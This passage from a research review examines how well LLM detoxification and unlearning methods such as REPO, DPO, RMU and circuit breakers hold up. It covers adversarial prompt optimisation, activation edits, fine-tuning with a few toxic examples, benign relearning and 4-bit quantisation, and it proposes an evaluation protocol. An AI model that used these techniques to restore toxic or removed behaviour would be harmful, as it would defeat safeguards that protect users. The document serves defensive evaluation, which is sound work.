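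Answer length also matters when comparing toxicity scores. The smallest BLOOMZ model had the lowest toxicity of the multilingual models, but its answers averaged 96 characters, compared with 524 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Jain and colleagues suspect that it scored well because its answers were short and poor.

Most of these tests use one prompt and one answer. Dan and colleagues cite a study that found that models became much more vulnerable as conversations grew longer, and that single-turn tests in English greatly underestimate the risk. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) found something similar for knowledge removal, where many methods that seemed to work on isolated questions failed when the model could draw on earlier dialogue or a correction. Stronger unlearning was more robust but made the answers worse. The 2026 study used only multiple-choice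 questions and two models.

### Five methods under attack

Sepahvand and colleagues tested REPO, their own method, and four others against adversaries who have the weights. They used these attacks:

- *Optimised prompts*: a computer searches for text that, when added to a prompt, makes the model behave like the original again.
- *Activation edits*: a program cancels the shift that unlearning caused in the model's representations while the model generates text.
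- *Retraining*: the adversary fine-tunes the model briefly, either on ten toxic examples or on 1,000 clean ones.

The table gives average Perspective scores on RealToxicityPrompts. Before any unlearning, GPT-2 medium scored 0.513 and Gemma 2B scored 0.486.

| Model and method | Before attack | Optimised prompts | Activation edit | Retrained, 10 toxic | Retrained, 1,000 clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
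| GPT-2 medium: REPO | 0.206 | 0.208 | 0.308 | 0.294 | 0.207 |
| GPT-2 medium: DPO | 0.224 | 0.660 | 0.315 | 0.357 | 0.237 |
| GPT-2 medium: NPO | 0.230 | 0.347 | 0.335 | 0.377 | 0.245 |
| GPT-2 medium: circuit breakers | 0.332 | 0.393 | 0.335 | 0.678 | 0.314 |
| GPT-2 medium: RMU | 0.363 | 0.389 | 0.525 | 0.463 | 0.362 |
| Gemma 2B: REPO | 0.215 | 0.217 | 0.217 | 0.257 | 0.216 |
| Gemma 2B: DPO | 0.244 | 0.269 | 0.248 | 0.304 | 0.304 |
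| Gemma 2B: NPO | 0.439 | 0.472 | 0.442 | 0.461 | 0.453 |
| Gemma 2B: circuit breakers | 0.412 | 0.428 | 0.415 | 0.402 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 2B: RMU | 0.356 | 0.358 | 0.357 | 0.579 | 0.344 |

Before the attacks, DPO looked almost as good as REPO on GPT-2 medium. Optimised prompts then raised the DPO-trained model's toxicity from 0.224 to 0.660, well above the original model's 0.513. On Gemma, the same kind of attack raised it only from 0.244 to 0.269. Results on one model are therefore a poor guide to results on another, even with the same method and kind of attack.

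REPO had the lowest toxicity in every column, but the size of its lead varied. Optimised prompts had almost no effect on it. But on GPT-2 medium, the activation edit undid about a third of its improvement and left its toxicity at 0.308, hardly better than DPO's 0.315. Ten toxic examples undid 29% of REPO's improvement and 46% of DPO's, so the models had evidently kept some ability to produce toxic text.

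A method that reduces toxicity only slightly can look robust because an attack has little to undo. Circuit breakers lowered Gemma's toxicity only from 0.486 to 0.412, and no attack changed it by more than 0.016 after that. The toxicity after an attack is therefore more informative than how much the attack raised it.

Four of the scores are higher than those of the original models, so recovery can't fully explain them. The attacks might make even a model that was never detoxified more toxic. Sepahvand and colleagues don't report how the same attacks affect the original models, so it is unclear how much of each increase is recovered behaviour.

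The models are also small. REPO's developers ran the attacks themselves and took them from earlier research on other methods, so an adversary who knew how REPO works might design a more effective attack.

### Why a little retraining brings behaviour back

Ten examples are too few to teach a model much about abuse, so retraining probably reactivates something that is still there. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tested this for knowledge useful in computer attacks. They had Llama 3.1 8B unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on 80% of them and tested it on the other 20%. The two parts shared as little information as possible, so the model could hardly have learned the tested facts from the retraining. Unlearning with RMU lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 28.7%, close to guessing, and retraining brought it back up to 54.6%.

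They explain this by the structure of the model's representations. Most of the variation between representations lies along a few dominant directions, which many different texts share. Unlearning mainly changes the model along these directions, because the largest gradients lie there. Retraining on related text produces large gradients in the same directions and quickly reverses the change. In a simplified model, the share of the change that retraining reverses along one direction is

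recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

where σ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time retraining has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2% along the second.

If this is right, unlearning should last longer when it avoids the dominant directions. Xiao and colleagues tested two ways of avoiding them, using a method that, like circuit breakers, turns representations away from their original direction. Without either, accuracy after retraining was 55.8%. Their own technique, which removes the dominant directions from the unlearning loss, lowered it only to 52.0%. An earlier technique, which removes them from the weight updates, lowered it to 37.2%, and the two together lowered it to 31.6%. General knowledge, measured by MMLU, fell only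 slightly, from 65.1 for the original model to 64.7. These results fit the explanation, but most of the benefit came from the earlier technique. Nobody knows yet whether the same approach would work for toxicity.

Retraining can restore forgotten information even when the new data isn't about the forgotten subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) had a model forget the names of fictitious authors, then fine-tuned it on one of two harmless datasets. One contained other facts about the same authors, and the other contained questions about the names of different authors, in the same wording as the forgotten questions. Training on the similarly worded questions restored the names more reliably. In one case, it restored names after a few steps, while training on the other facts restored none even after many.

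Unlearning may have taught the model to avoid a form of question more than to forget the answer, so training on questions of that form undid the avoidance. Yoon and colleagues found that paraphrasing the forget set in many ways before unlearning made the forgetting last longer. This would be easy to try with toxic examples, which often come from a single source and share its style.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's general safety training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini produced threats and sexual insults after training on Dolly, a collection of everyday instructions, though it had not done so before. Dan and colleagues report that a little toxic training text in one language can cause safety to collapse in others, and that teaching a model a new language can weaken its refusals even when none of the text is harmful.

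Pruning, which removes some of a model's weights, may give more lasting protection. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) compared instruction-trained models with pruned versions after fine-tuning both on Dolly. Llama 3.1 8B had a harmfulness score of 0.300 without pruning and 0.036 with it. The benefit was smaller for Qwen 2.5 14B (0.204 and 0.083) and smaller still for Qwen 2.5 32B (0.224 and 0.153). Pruning may therefore protect larger models less, although three models are too few to establish a trend.

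### Low-precision storage

Developers usually evaluate a model with 16 or more bits per weight, but many users run a version with 8 or 4. This compression, called quantisation, rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values (16 values with 4 bits). Unlearning usually changes each weight very slightly, to protect the model's other abilities, so rounding can erase the change.

Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, tested whether unlearning changes weights enough to alter their rounded values, using a version of Llama 2 7B trained on BBC news articles. They made it forget some of the articles by gradient ascent with a retain loss, which changed each weight by about 0.00003 on average. When they divided the whole range of weights evenly, neighbouring 4-bit values were 0.268 apart, so a change of 0.00003 had about one chance in 9,000 of moving a weight to a different rounded value. When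 they divided the range separately for each block of weights, 99.94% of the weights still rounded to the same value as before unlearning.

They then tested the models' recall of the forgotten articles and their knowledge of the articles they should have kept. Both scores measure overlap with the correct text, from 0 to 100:

| Version | Forgotten text, 16-bit | Forgotten text, 4-bit | Retained knowledge, 16-bit | Retained knowledge, 4-bit |
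|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.2 | 36.2 | 53.9 | 47.7 |
| Ascent with retain loss | 0.0 | 24.4 | 0.7 | 49.0 |
| Ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| QUAIL, best 4-bit forgetting | 0.0 | 24.2 | 12.7 | 45.6 |

Rounding the unlearned model to 4 bits restored about two thirds of the recall that the original model shows at that precision. It also restored knowledge the model was meant to keep, which unlearning had almost wiped out. The full-precision unlearned model was therefore too damaged to release, and a gentler edit might behave differently. Unlearning by plain gradient ascent held up after rounding, but that model had lost everything, including the knowledge it was meant to keep.

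Mishra and Mehreen propose QUAIL as a remedy. It adds a training term that forces the new model's logits further from the original's. They conclude that it makes forgetting more robust, but their results for news text give little support for this. The best setting lowered 4-bit recall only from 24.4 to 24.2, and every other setting raised it.

Other methods may do better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that its method kept recall low at 4 bits on news and books. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) attributes the failure to forgetting that depends on a few very sensitive directions in the weights and reports better results from steering training away from them.

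These experiments concern memorised text. Rounding could also have the opposite effect on toxicity, because it can make an ordinary model less toxic. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a Llama model's toxicity score fell from 88.9 to 76.6 with one 4-bit method and to 87.0 with another. A detoxified model could therefore lose some of its unlearning at 4 bits without becoming more toxic overall. Researchers would have to compare it with the original model at the same precision to detect this.

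Stereotyping seems more likely to worsen after quantization. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) tested three instruction-trained models on BBQ. At 3 bits, between 6% and 21% of the items that had shown no bias at full precision produced stereotyped answers, and the models chose "unknown" less often. Standard quality measures didn't reveal the change. For safety in general, *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) describes the evidence on quantization after training as inconclusive.

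### A protocol for adversarial tests

A before-and-after comparison on ordinary prompts needs these additions:

1. State what the adversary can do. For a hosted chatbot, test engineered prompts, several languages and long conversations. For a model with public weights, add optimised prompts, activation edits and retraining. A hosted model that customers can fine-tune also needs the retraining tests.
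2. Attack the original model in the same way. The share of the improvement that survives is (original under attack − detoxified under attack) / (original − detoxified). Suppose an attack raises the original from 0.50 to 0.70 and the detoxified model from 0.20 to 0.40. The detoxified model's toxicity has doubled, but the whole improvement of 0.30 has survived.
3. Adapt the attacks to the method, and have someone other than its developers run them. For Quark, the obvious first test is to leave out the reward token or use a low one. For REPO, which trains on the final layer, an attack should also target earlier layers.
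4. Retrain on a few toxic examples, on ordinary instructions and on harmless text worded like the forget set. Measure toxicity repeatedly during retraining, because Yoon and colleagues found that recovery can peak partway through.
5. Test every precision that users will run, and compare each with the original model at that precision.
6. Use several scorers, including at least one that people have checked on implicit hate in the languages tested.
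7. Report the worst result beside the average. Over the four attacks on GPT-2 medium, DPO's average toxicity was 0.39 and its worst was 0.66, while REPO's figures were 0.25 and 0.31. The worst figure matters more when an adversary can try every attack and keep the one that works.
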